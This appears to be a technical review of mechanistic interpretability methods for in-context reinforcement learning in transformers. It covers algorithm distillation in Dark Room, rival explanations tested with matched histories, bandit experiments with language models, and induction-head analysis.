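# Mechanistic interpretability methods for in-context reinforcement learning in transformers

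## In-context reinforcement learning and the parts of a transformer

In-context reinforcement learning occurs when a model improves at a reward-based task by using what it reads in its context, with no change to its weights. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent improves because a training procedure adjusts its weights after it has acted. A model that learns in context instead receives an episode history as input, which is a record of its past states, actions and rewards. The record usually covers several attempts at the same task, and the model's actions improve as the record grows. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, though recurrent neural networks with the same ability date from 2016.

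*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual explanation, the hypothesis that the network's forward pass (the single sweep of computation from input to output) carries out some reinforcement-learning algorithm on the history. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's weights and internal activations to find the computation behind its behaviour, offers ways to test this hypothesis. Reward curves alone cannot test it, because a model that keeps an estimate of how good every situation is can earn the same score on an easy task as a model that just returns to wherever it last got a reward.

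### Reinforcement learning and the Dark Room task

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. One step of experience (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition, and an episode is a run of transitions from a starting state to a stopping point.

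Dark Room, one of the tasks that Laskin and colleagues used, is small enough to follow by hand. The room is a 9 by 9 grid with a goal on one square. The agent observes only its own coordinates. At each step it can move left, right, up or down or stay put, and it receives a reward of 1 every time it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. After 20 steps the episode ends and the agent returns to the centre, but the goal stays in the same place for every episode of that task. No square is more than eight moves from the centre, so an agent that knows where the goal is can easily reach it in one episode. Without that knowledge, it can visit at most 20 new squares per episode and would need at least four episodes to check the whole room. Only the rewards distinguish one task from another, so a model that finds the goal faster in its tenth episode than in its first must have used something in the history.

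A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π ]

Q(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that takes action a first and then follows the policy. Given Q for the best possible policy, an agent can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q in each state.

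Agents mostly have to estimate these quantities from experience. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does it one transition at a time. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent computes the TD error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of that error, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. The error is positive when the step turned out better than the old estimate implied. Take Dark Room with all estimates at 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The agent steps onto the goal from a neighbouring square, so δ = 1, and the neighbour's value rises to 0.5. Later the agent enters that neighbour from a square one further out. There is no reward for this, but δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the outer square's value rises to 0.225. Knowledge of the goal has spread backwards by one square.

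Q-learning applies the same idea to state-action pairs:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Because the formula assumes the best next action, whatever the agent in fact does next, Q-learning can estimate the values of a good policy from the experience of a poor one.

An agent could also solve Dark Room without a table of values by tracking the probability that each square is the goal, ruling out squares it has visited without reward, and heading for one of the rest. These probabilities form a belief state, which is a probability distribution over possible tasks or hidden states given the history so far. The multi-armed bandit is an even simpler setting for both approaches, with a single state and a handful of actions, or "arms", whose average rewards are unknown.

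### The transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. For a language model a token is a fragment of text; for a model of episode histories it may be a state, a reward or an entire transition. The network turns each token into a vector, and each position in the sequence then keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the change at one position in layer l as

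h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the residual stream, a the output of the layer's attention heads and f the output of its feed-forward part. (The formula leaves out normalisation and the encoding of position.) Since everything is a sum, a component in the first layer can write something that a component in the fifth layer reads directly. A circuit, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines it, is a sparse part of this network of connections that is responsible for a given behaviour.

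Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ from the residual stream. From each position j it also computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. It then compares the query with every key:

wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √D )

D is the dimension of the vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. In a causal transformer, the type relevant here, j runs only over positions up to and including i.

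A head's query and key weights determine what it matches, and its separate value and output weights determine what it copies. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) splits each head into a query-key circuit and an output-value circuit. If the agent in Dark Room stands on square (3, 5), a head could match that square with earlier visits to (3, 5) and copy either the action taken there or the reward that followed. The attention weights would look alike in both cases. The letters Q and V in attention formulas stand for query and value vectors, not for Q(s, a) and V(s).

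*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. They can combine information already present at a position, but they cannot bring in information from other positions. So if the model's action depends on a reward forty positions back, some chain of attention heads carried that information forward. After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream into a score for each possible output. The query token is the position that holds the current state, and researchers read out the action there. Context tokens are the positions that hold past experience. Theorists have shown that a forward pass can carry out TD learning, so the architecture does not rule out a real learning algorithm.

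### How models come to learn in context

The oldest method uses a recurrent network, which reads one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) drew a task at random, let the network play a fixed number of episodes in it, and cleared the hidden state only when the task changed. At each step the network received the environment's new state, its own last action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights, without correct actions to imitate, to raise the total discounted reward over all the episodes of a task. A network that explored early and later used what it found therefore scored better than one that never explored. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as two speeds of learning, slow in the weights and fast in the hidden state.

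The network of Duan and colleagues worked well for short trials. On random decision processes with ten states and five actions, it collected a total reward of 156.2 over ten episodes, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm they tested. Over 100 episodes, the network collected 1,913.7, less than the best hand-designed algorithm's 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suspected that the outer training problem gets harder as the trials get longer.

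Algorithm distillation replaces the reward signal with imitation, but what the model imitates is a learner. Laskin and colleagues began by running an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saving everything it did, from the first clumsy episodes to the last competent ones. For the Dark Room family they collected 2,000 such learning histories with A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together. They then cut out stretches long enough to span several episodes and trained a causal transformer to predict each recorded action from what came before it. The loss is

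−log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

summed over the steps of the histories, where oₜ is the current observation and hₜ₋₁ the history up to the previous step. The recorded agent keeps getting better, so a model that predicts its next action well has to infer how good the policy in the context is and also what a slightly improved policy would do. At test time the model starts with an empty context in a new task, acts, and appends each transition to the context, which keeps only the most recent ones.

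Published accounts disagree about what one token holds in algorithm distillation. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) write in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that the method gives the elements of a transition separate embeddings in one long sequence. Moeini and colleagues list it among the models that stack the previous action, the reward and the current state into a single token. The difference matters mainly for interpretability, because it determines whether a reward has its own position where a head can attend and a researcher can intervene. Anyone who retrains the model should therefore check the input format before interpreting an attention map.

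Lee and colleagues designed the decision-pretrained transformer. Each training example consists of a set of transitions from a task, a query state, and the optimal action for that state in that task. The transitions need not show any learning; for their version of Dark Room, they came from random movement. Each context token is a single vector that stacks one transition's state, action, next state and reward. Lee and colleagues left out positional encodings because the order of the transitions seldom matters. They train the model to predict the optimal action after every prefix of the set, starting with no transitions.

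Lee and colleagues put the query state first in the sequence, which can mislead an analyst. In a causal transformer, that position cannot attend to anything after it, so its output is only a prediction made without the context transitions. The model produces its informed prediction at the last context token, where it must combine information about the query state and the transitions.

Their Dark Room also differs from the original, with a 10 by 10 grid, episodes of 100 steps and a start in the corner during tests. On 20 goals held out from training, the model received random datasets with an average total reward of 1.1 and then earned an average return of 61.5. If the dataset contained a transition to the goal, the model went straight to it. Lee and colleagues also proved that a slightly modified version of the model behaves exactly like posterior sampling, which draws one task at random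 from the belief state and then acts optimally for that task. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly. The theorem describes the probabilities of the model's actions but does not explain how the layers compute them.

Language models can be given the same kind of task, but their tokens are fragments of text, and their basic training objective is to predict the next fragment. A user writes past attempts and their rewards into the prompt and asks for another attempt, so one state or reward may be spread over several tokens. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) presents language models as in-context reinforcement learners. Its review of earlier work, as of mid-2025, reports that most studies had used small models trained from scratch in games or robotics. It also reports that in bandit experiments with pretrained language models, researchers often had to add artificial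 aids, and the models still did worse than standard bandit algorithms.

The decision transformer resembles these models and is easily confused with them. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) represents each time step with three tokens, in this order: the return-to-go (the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode), the state and the action. The model is trained to predict the action from the state token. During training, the return-to-go comes from the recorded data. At test time, the user supplies a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the episode proceeds. In the paper's shortest-path example, a model trained only on random walks on a graph can produce optimal paths when the user asks for the highest possible return.

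A decision transformer therefore does not have to learn from experience how to do better, because its input includes the desired level of performance. Its context is also short. Chen and colleagues used the last 30 steps for most Atari games, whose episodes can run to thousands of steps. Moeini and colleagues exclude the method from their survey because it does not show improvement as the context grows. A target return would also be of little use in Dark Room, because it does not specify the goal's location, which the model could determine only with memory of earlier episodes.

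### What algorithm distillation achieved in Dark Room

Laskin and colleagues' most informative comparison is with a model they call expert distillation. It has the same architecture, reads the same kind of token and also has a context that spans several episodes. It differs only in its training data, which contain the behaviour of agents that have already finished learning.

In Dark Room, the model trained on learning histories (algorithm distillation) improved over successive episodes with its weights frozen, and matched a recurrent *RL²* agent that had trained for a billion steps. Expert distillation stayed flat or got worse. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the training data. An expert goes directly to the goal, so its episodes contain no examples of searching, which is the first thing the model has to do in a new room. When they filled the context in advance with episodes from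 a partly trained agent, expert distillation roughly maintained that agent's performance, while algorithm distillation improved on it until it was close to optimal. A long context is evidently not enough by itself, and the training data also have to show an agent improving.

Learning also depended on context length. The first signs appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. The paper's text gives the environment for this test as Dark Room, but the figure's caption gives it as Dark Key-to-Door, a related environment where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The number of training tasks also made a large difference. In Dark Key-to-Door, which has 6,561 possible tasks, models trained on 18 tasks or fewer showed no in-context learning on new tasks. Models trained on 37 to 151 tasks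 learned a little, and the best models were trained on 1,212 or more.

Laskin and colleagues also report that the distilled model learns from fewer steps than the algorithm it imitates. This happens because the source algorithm pooled experience from 100 copies of the agent running in parallel, while the transformer imitated the history of one copy, in which progress per step looks fast. When they repeated the experiment with a single copy, they got a similar speed-up by keeping only every tenth episode of the history. The source algorithm still reached a slightly higher final score.

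All of this evidence is about behaviour, and researchers dispute whether that behaviour reflects a learned reinforcement-learning algorithm or something narrower. Researchers can observe activations by recording attention weights or residual-stream vectors while the model reads a history, then checking whether they encode a quantity such as a TD error or a belief about the goal. They can also intervene on activations by removing a component, replacing its output with a baseline or inserting the corresponding output from another run, and then measure how the model's action changes.

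## Choosing a model and naming the rival explanations

Different computations can produce the same reward curve, so before looking inside the model, researchers need to list candidate explanations and find some histories for which those explanations imply different actions. A researcher who considers only one explanation can usually find an attention pattern that seems to support it.

### The objection to algorithm distillation

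Sam Marks doubted that the models of Laskin and colleagues had learned a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. In Dark Room a "task" is just a choice of goal square. That makes 81 tasks, all with the same room, the same moves and the same starting point, and the training data held 2,000 learning histories, or roughly 25 for every possible goal. Once the history contains a reward, the location of the goal is no longer in doubt. So a model could do well with a simple rule: if there is a reward in the history, go to the square where it came, and otherwise move about like an untrained agent. (Marks's own version sends the agent to the square where a rewarded episode ended. Episodes in Dark Room last 20 steps whether or not the agent finds the goal, so the rule works better with the rewarded square itself.)

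Laskin and colleagues took success in Dark Room as a sign that the model had learned credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a reward. Marks's rule earns the same rewards without credit assignment, because the reward arrives on the goal square. Marks allowed for refinements to the rule, such as trying another part of the room after an episode without reward. He would have changed his mind if a model distilled from Dark Room had learned a very different task in context, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

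Marks can also explain why expert distillation failed, even though that model received histories just as long. Laskin and colleagues blamed the lack of searching in its training data. Marks's explanation is that training never taught the model to use the rewards. Every expert episode reaches the goal, so the model sees no failed episodes and cannot learn to react differently to failure. It might keep walking to the same goal square from its training.

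Two of Laskin and colleagues' results give mixed evidence on whether expert distillation uses rewards. When its context came from a partly trained agent, expert distillation roughly maintained that agent's performance, as it would if it copied the route and ignored the rewards. But in Dark Key-to-Door, where each episode starts on a random square, expert distillation improved slightly. Laskin and colleagues think that the agent sometimes started close to the first goal and could then identify it. If they are right, the model did not entirely ignore rewards.

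The other environments are only slightly harder for Marks's rule. In Watermaze, the agent sees colour images of a three-dimensional maze, and the goal can be anywhere in a continuous space. Coloured patterns on the walls let the agent recognise places it has been, so returning to a rewarded place still works. Laskin and colleagues also distilled UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that favours arms it has seldom tried. During training, the reward was more likely to lie under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and they reversed this in the test. The distilled model did nearly as well as UCB, so it had evidently not memorised a preference for odd arms, but it could have done this with a rule such as "repeat the arm that has paid best so far".

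Others were less dismissive than Marks, though not as surprised as Marks's opponents. Sequence models can already imitate many kinds of agent, so roughly imitating a learning agent is only a small step further, and a model could easily contain both a shortcut and some real distillation of the algorithm. I doubt that more reward curves from the same tasks would decide between these views.

Víctor Levoso Fernández, in the project proposal *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, suggested examining the model's internals instead. He wanted to retrain it on toy grid tasks and check whether Marks's reading holds, and whether that changes with the model's size or the number of tasks. He planned to adapt TransformerLens, a software library for recording and changing a transformer's activations, and to build a tool for feeding the model invented histories. *Decision Transformer Interpretability*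 had already offered evidence that circuit analysis works on a small decision transformer in a grid world, and Levoso mentioned its code as a possible starting point. He thought a negative answer would also be useful. He does not appear to have published any results from the project.

### Five explanations and their predictions

Marks's rule is the simplest candidate. A model that returns to a rewarded place needs to find a reward in its history, identify the square where it was received and move there. Its behaviour should depend on the location of the last reward and on almost nothing else in the history.

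A model could also imitate a stage of training by estimating how far the recorded agent has progressed and then acting like an agent at a slightly later stage, which is close to what the training loss rewards. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* reports that distilled models inherit the suboptimal behaviour of their source algorithms, mainly because those algorithms update gradually. Laskin and colleagues' model learned in far fewer steps than its source, which is evidence against stage imitation, although their explanation (parallel copies of the agent) may account for the difference. If the model imitates stages, the recorded agent's competence should matter even when the goal is obvious. For example, the model should act more skilfully after a history containing a direct walk to the goal than after one containing a long ramble that ends there.

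The model may instead infer the task and act on its belief about where the goal is. Failed visits would then influence its actions as much as successful ones. Lee and colleagues proved that an idealised decision-pretrained transformer acts as if it were sampling from such a belief. In algorithm distillation, context length limits this inference, because a full search of Dark Room can take more steps than the context holds, and the model then loses the earliest steps before the search is over.

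Under value updating, the model would estimate Q from the transitions in its context. Reward would then spread backwards along the route the agent took, so the model should prefer actions that have led towards reward before, even if a route it has never tried is shorter.

A model that plans with a learned map would represent which square each move leads to and look for a route to the reward. It should take shortcuts and, if the map comes from the context and not from the weights, change its route when someone moves a wall. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a transformer that learns the environment's dynamics and simulates outcomes before it acts. That method includes planning by design, so its good results on variants of Dark Room are no evidence that an ordinary distilled model plans.

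### Four matched histories

Matched histories are two episode histories of equal length that differ only in the fact under test, such as one reward. They let a researcher attribute a change in the action to that fact. (They are also the usual starting point for copying activations from one run into another.)

This example uses a Dark Room episode shortened to six steps. The agent starts in the centre, stays put for one step, then moves up, right, down, down and left. The first move down takes it to square A, immediately right of the centre, and the last move takes it to square B, immediately below the centre. It has now visited every neighbour of the centre except the one on the left. A new episode then begins with the agent back in the centre. The table shows the next action under each explanation for four versions of the rewards.

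| Rewards in the history | Return to last rewarded place | Imitate a stage | Act on a belief | Update values | Plan with a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at A | Right | Nearly random | Right | Up | Right |
| None (reward erased) | Random | Nearly random | Left | Random | Random |
| 1 at B (reward moved) | Down | Nearly random | Down | Up | Down |
| 1 at A, then 0.5 at B | Down | Nearly random | No clear prediction | Up | Right |

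Under stage imitation, the model moves nearly at random in every version because the recorded agent always looks like a beginner. The belief column assumes that the model picks the action with the highest expected reward, so after an unrewarded episode it tries the one neighbouring square it has not visited. A model that used posterior sampling would instead pick one of the 75 unvisited squares at random and head towards it. The map column assumes that the model knows the room's layout and has no special rule for exploring. It could have learned the layout in its weights because every task shares it.

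The value column assumes that all Q estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5 as before, and that the reward is at A. After one pass through the history in order, only the move that entered A has a positive value, 0.5. On the second pass, the move before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. On the third pass, "up" from the centre rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.10, so the agent now prefers it to "right", which stays at 0 because the agent never tried it there. A model that made only one or two passes would still choose at random at the centre, and one whose estimates generalised between neighbouring squares might well go right. A researcher has to specify such details before running the test, because otherwise the explanation can be made to fit any result.

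We can erase a reward by replacing it with a 0 or by masking it. For a belief-tracking model, a 0 means that A is not the goal, whereas masking leaves A as a possible goal, so right becomes as good a choice as left. Laskin and colleagues masked 30% of the input tokens at random during Dark Room training, so their model was trained on missing information but never on a reward of 0.5. An odd response to the fourth history could simply be due to that unfamiliar value. A real test would also use full 20-step episodes and many routes.

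### What behaviour cannot settle

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal procedure. They search for histories on which the candidate algorithms disagree and fix that set before examining the transformer. They then measure how far the model's action probabilities are from each candidate's, using the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities) averaged over the histories. If every two candidates are at least Δ apart, the model is within ε of one of them, and Δ > 2ε, then that candidate must be the nearest.

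In the table, returning to the last reward and updating values are 0.75 apart on average, because they disagree completely on three of the four histories. Returning and planning are only 0.25 apart on average, and they differ only on the fourth history. This rule guarantees that a model is closer to planning than to returning only if the model is within 0.125 of the planner.

Wu and colleagues first trained transformers to imitate a Bayesian planner, UCB and Q-learning, and the transformers matched all three closely. So training can produce both beliefs and values, at least on small tasks. They then trained models from rewards alone on a task where the agent can give up reward for noisy evidence before it names a hidden answer. Models trained on the final outcome acted most like the Bayesian planner, while those trained on scores for immediate progress acted most like a rule that looks one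 step ahead. The researchers decoded beliefs from both kinds of model with similar error, so finding a belief inside a model would not have revealed which decision rule it used.

The procedure finds the nearest candidate on the list, but Wu and colleagues state that it does not identify a unique internal algorithm. Some algorithms behave identically on every possible history. For example, in a bandit with win-or-lose rewards and a standard prior, the belief about each arm depends only on its number of wins and losses, so a model that stores the counts can always act the same way as one that stores the belief.

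Value updating and planning can also coincide. Suppose that a model repeats Q-learning updates over its recorded transitions until the estimates stop changing. In a room where moves have fixed results, the estimates then satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

for every recorded transition. A planner whose map contains only those transitions solves exactly the same equations, and if both give untried actions a value of 0, they always choose alike. Only their intermediate steps differ. One computes TD errors and the other follows possible routes through future squares, which is something that a researcher could look for in the activations.

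Belief-tracking and planning are easier to tell apart. In Dark Room, a planner that prefers new squares acts just like the belief-tracker on the first three histories, but an environment whose walls move between tasks could distinguish a model that has to learn its map from one that only has to locate a goal.

### Language models in bandit tasks

Pretrained language models call for more rival explanations because they bring habits from their training text. They can also fail at a bandit task either by misreading the record or by not exploring. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested only whether models read the record correctly. They gave models a full record of rewards for five arms and asked which arm had the best average so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse as the record grew longer and as the best two arms drew closer together,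 while GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. When the best arm depended on other information that changed each round, a simple linear regression still outperformed the language models. So when recent models play a plain bandit task poorly, the cause is probably not a failure to work out averages.

Training can make a language model's choices greedier, meaning that it more often takes the arm that looks best at the moment. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandits with five arms. One version received a reward whenever it made the same choice as UCB, which gives each arm the score

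average reward + C √(log t / N)

and picks the highest, where t is the number of pulls so far, N the number of pulls of that arm and C a constant. Over 300 rounds, the larger trained model chose the best arm 85.7% of the time. UCB itself managed 80.6% and the model before training 63.1%. But in 9.4% of episodes the trained model never chose the best arm again after round 150, compared with 4.7% for UCB and none for the untrained model. Average reward hides these failures. There were only 64 episodes, so the difference between the trained model and UCB comes down to six episodes against three.

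The trained model's written reasoning suggests why it stopped trying good arms. In 98% of cases, it used a formula with log(N + 1) in place of log t. In real UCB, a neglected arm's score rises with t until the algorithm tries that arm again. With the altered formula the score stays fixed, so the model may never return to a good arm that started badly. The altered formula also matched the model's choices better than UCB did, although the model made frequent arithmetic errors. The list of rival explanations should therefore include both the algorithm that produced the training signal and simpler variants of it. However, the prompts already gave the number of pulls and the average for each arm, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would compute them from an episode history.

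Action names can matter more than rewards. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the labels. Their measure of regret runs from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst. With random strings as labels, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16, close to the 0.15 of a UCB algorithm. It scored 0.00 when the arms were correctly labelled "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and 0.79 when the top and bottom labels were swapped. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score changed much less on the same test, from 0.13 to 0.27, but it reached 0.56 with misleading labels in a clothing-recommendation task. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, which should be enough to show an effect as large as Qwen's.

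They also found that negative rewards caused much more exploration than positive ones, even when the differences between the arms were the same. This complicates matched histories, because changing a reward from 1 to −1 may change the model's overall tendency to explore as well as its estimate of one arm. Using random labels, reshuffling them between runs, and keeping all rewards the same sign avoids the worst of these problems. Other researchers have fitted reinforcement-learning formulas to the choices of Llama models, then searched the models' activations for the quantities in those formulas.

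### Which model to open

A small transformer trained from scratch on the task has no associations with words like "Highest", and a researcher can control all of its training data. This makes it better for testing whether training on histories can produce a given algorithm. The result may not carry over to a language model, which learned from text and may solve the same task differently. A researcher with a question about language models has to study one, with the precautions above.

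Laskin and colleagues' standard model has four layers, each with four attention heads, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Its 16 heads are few enough to examine one at a time. In-context learning appeared at every size they tried, though deeper and wider models performed better in Dark Key-to-Door. Levoso hoped to use fewer than four layers, and thought that failing to do so would suggest that the model was doing something interesting. However, a model that is too shallow could bias the answer. If each layer made one pass of Q-learning through the history, the value explanation in the example above would need three layers, so a two-layer model could never confirm it. It is safer to train models of several depths and check whether the behaviour on matched histories changes. Laskin and colleagues also normalised the residual stream after each addition, which rescales earlier layers' outputs.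 Anyone retraining the model for analysis could instead normalise the input to each component, which would make the residual stream easier to separate into each component's contribution.

Using separate tokens for state, action and reward makes it easier to tell which of them a head reads, but the context becomes three times longer than with one token per transition. Four episodes of Dark Room contain 80 transitions, so each head would compare 240 positions instead of 80, or about nine times as many pairs.

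Finally, the history can come from the researcher or from the model's own actions. A history supplied by the researcher stays the same whatever the model does, which is essential for matched comparisons. The decision-pretrained transformer suits this well because it was trained on fixed sets of transitions, some of them collected by random movement. A distilled model was trained on the records of gradually improving agents, so an invented history can easily differ from its training data. If the model generates its own history, the inputs are natural, but changing one action alters everything that follows, so the original and changed runs no longer match.

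Agreement on supplied histories is only part of the evidence, because small disagreements add up when the model acts for itself. Wu and colleagues proved that if two policies differ by at most ε on every possible history, their expected returns over H steps differ by at most BHε, where B is the largest possible return. For a 20-step episode and ε = 0.01, that allows a gap of up to a fifth of B. A candidate that passes the matched comparisons should therefore also be run alongside the model in new rooms, both starting from an empty context, to see whether they find the goal at a similar rate.

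## Attention analysis and induction heads

Since only attention heads move information between positions, researchers often start by recording the attention weights, which takes a single forward pass. They still need to know which pattern to look for. The best-studied example comes from induction heads in language models, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. A head that looks up earlier visits to a square in the Dark Room gridworld could work in the same way.

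### How an induction head works

In the context K M P K, M followed the first K, so an induction head should make M more likely as the next token. One ordinary attention layer cannot do this, because M's position initially contains no information about the K before it. The circuit therefore uses two heads in different layers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | M | P | K |
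| Previous token, added by layer 1 | none | K | M | P |
| Does it match the current token, K? | no | yes | no | no |

Suppose a sequence has token K at positions 1 and 4 and token M at position 2. In layer 1, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the residual stream. The copy occupies different directions from the position's own token, so later layers can read the two separately. Position 2 now encodes both its own token, M, and the previous token, K. In layer 2, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, K, and compares it with the previous-token information at every position. Position 2 matches, so the head attends there, copies M and raises M's score. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

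Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found the induction head circuit in the weights of a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward blocks. They trained it on lists of item-label pairs followed by one of the items, whose label it had to predict. The layer-1 weights made each position attend to the one before it. The layer-2 weights matched the current item against what layer 1 had retrieved, and the output weights passed on the token that layer 2 had found.

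Other models can perform induction differently. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a circuit that uses token positions. An earlier head finds the most recent earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. A search only for previous-token heads could miss this circuit.

### Scoring heads and removing them

The standard test uses random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, generated 50 random tokens, repeated them in the same order, and computed for each head

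S = Σᵢ a( r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁ )

where r′ᵢ is the i-th token of the repeat, rᵢ₊₁ is the token that followed its first occurrence, and a is the attention weight from one to the other. They averaged over 1,000 such sequences and divided by the total attention, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Random tokens rule out the possibility that the model is using word associations from its training text.

This score measures only where a head attends, which Olsson and colleagues call prefix matching. Their definition of an induction head also requires copying: the head's output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. A head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying, as one head in a 13-billion-parameter model did, with scores of 0.85 and 0.20. On parallel text in English, French and German, this head attended to the word whose translation should come next. Olsson and colleagues guess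 that later layers process its output further.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training to find out whether induction heads matter for in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as a model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too.

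Olsson and colleagues' best evidence comes from ablation, which means removing or blocking a component and measuring the effect. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for small models with feed-forward layers, because heads can interact with those layers in complicated ways. They did no ablations on their largest models, where their only evidence is that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. They acknowledge that other circuits spanning several layers might form in the same period and produce much of the in-context learning.

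Olsson and colleagues include a stricter test that Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran on two-layer models. He replaced a head's attention scores with those predicted by the explanation of that head. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference from removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens recovered another 10%. The simple rule therefore explained most of the induction head's effect, but about a quarter remained unexplained even with two-token matches. The same test would suit a model of episode histories, because the researcher must state exactly where the head should attend.

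### Evidence from larger models

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations on 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, measuring accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. Removing induction heads at first seemed to reduce accuracy more than removing random heads. But function-vector heads also tend to have high induction scores, so the researchers repeated the test without removing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduced accuracy a lot.

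Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. When Yin and Steinhardt measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters.

The obvious measure of in-context reinforcement learning is the improvement in reward from the first episode to the tenth, but an ablation that ruined the first episode could make this improvement look larger. Olsson and colleagues similarly found that removing most heads other than induction heads increased their in-context learning score. They think this happened because the damage hurt ordinary prediction, which left more for the context to contribute. Researchers should report performance in early and late episodes separately, along with the change in action on matched histories.

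The relative effects of the two kinds of head also depend on model size. In the smallest of Yin and Steinhardt's models, with 70 million parameters, the effects were similar. The standard model of Laskin and colleagues is far smaller, so results from billion-parameter models are weak evidence against a role for induction heads in it. It also has only 16 heads, so the usual practice of removing the top 2% is impossible, since 2% of 16 is less than one head.

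### Partial matches

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that when exact matches are rare, an induction head can do something more useful than the exact search that many descriptions attribute to it. They trained transformers on sequences in which the probability of each token depends on the previous k tokens. A simple predictor would find every earlier occurrence of the last k tokens and count what came next. This n-gram estimate fails when that exact run of tokens has hardly ever occurred.

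D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer circuit can smooth these counts. Heads in layer 1 copy the previous k tokens into each position, and the layer-2 head gives each position a weight proportional to

exp( β × number of matching tokens )

where β sets how sharply the head favours better matches. (Each of the k places can also have its own β.) Take k = 2 and β = 2, and suppose the context contains one full match, three half matches and four positions with no match. Their weights before normalisation are about 54.6, 7.4 each and 1 each. The full match then gets 68% of the attention, the half matches share 27% and the rest share 5%. A very large β turns this back into exact counting.

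A token that marks the start of the sequence allows another kind of smoothing. If the head always gives this token some attention, the token adds the same small amount of evidence for every possible next token, like starting each count above zero.

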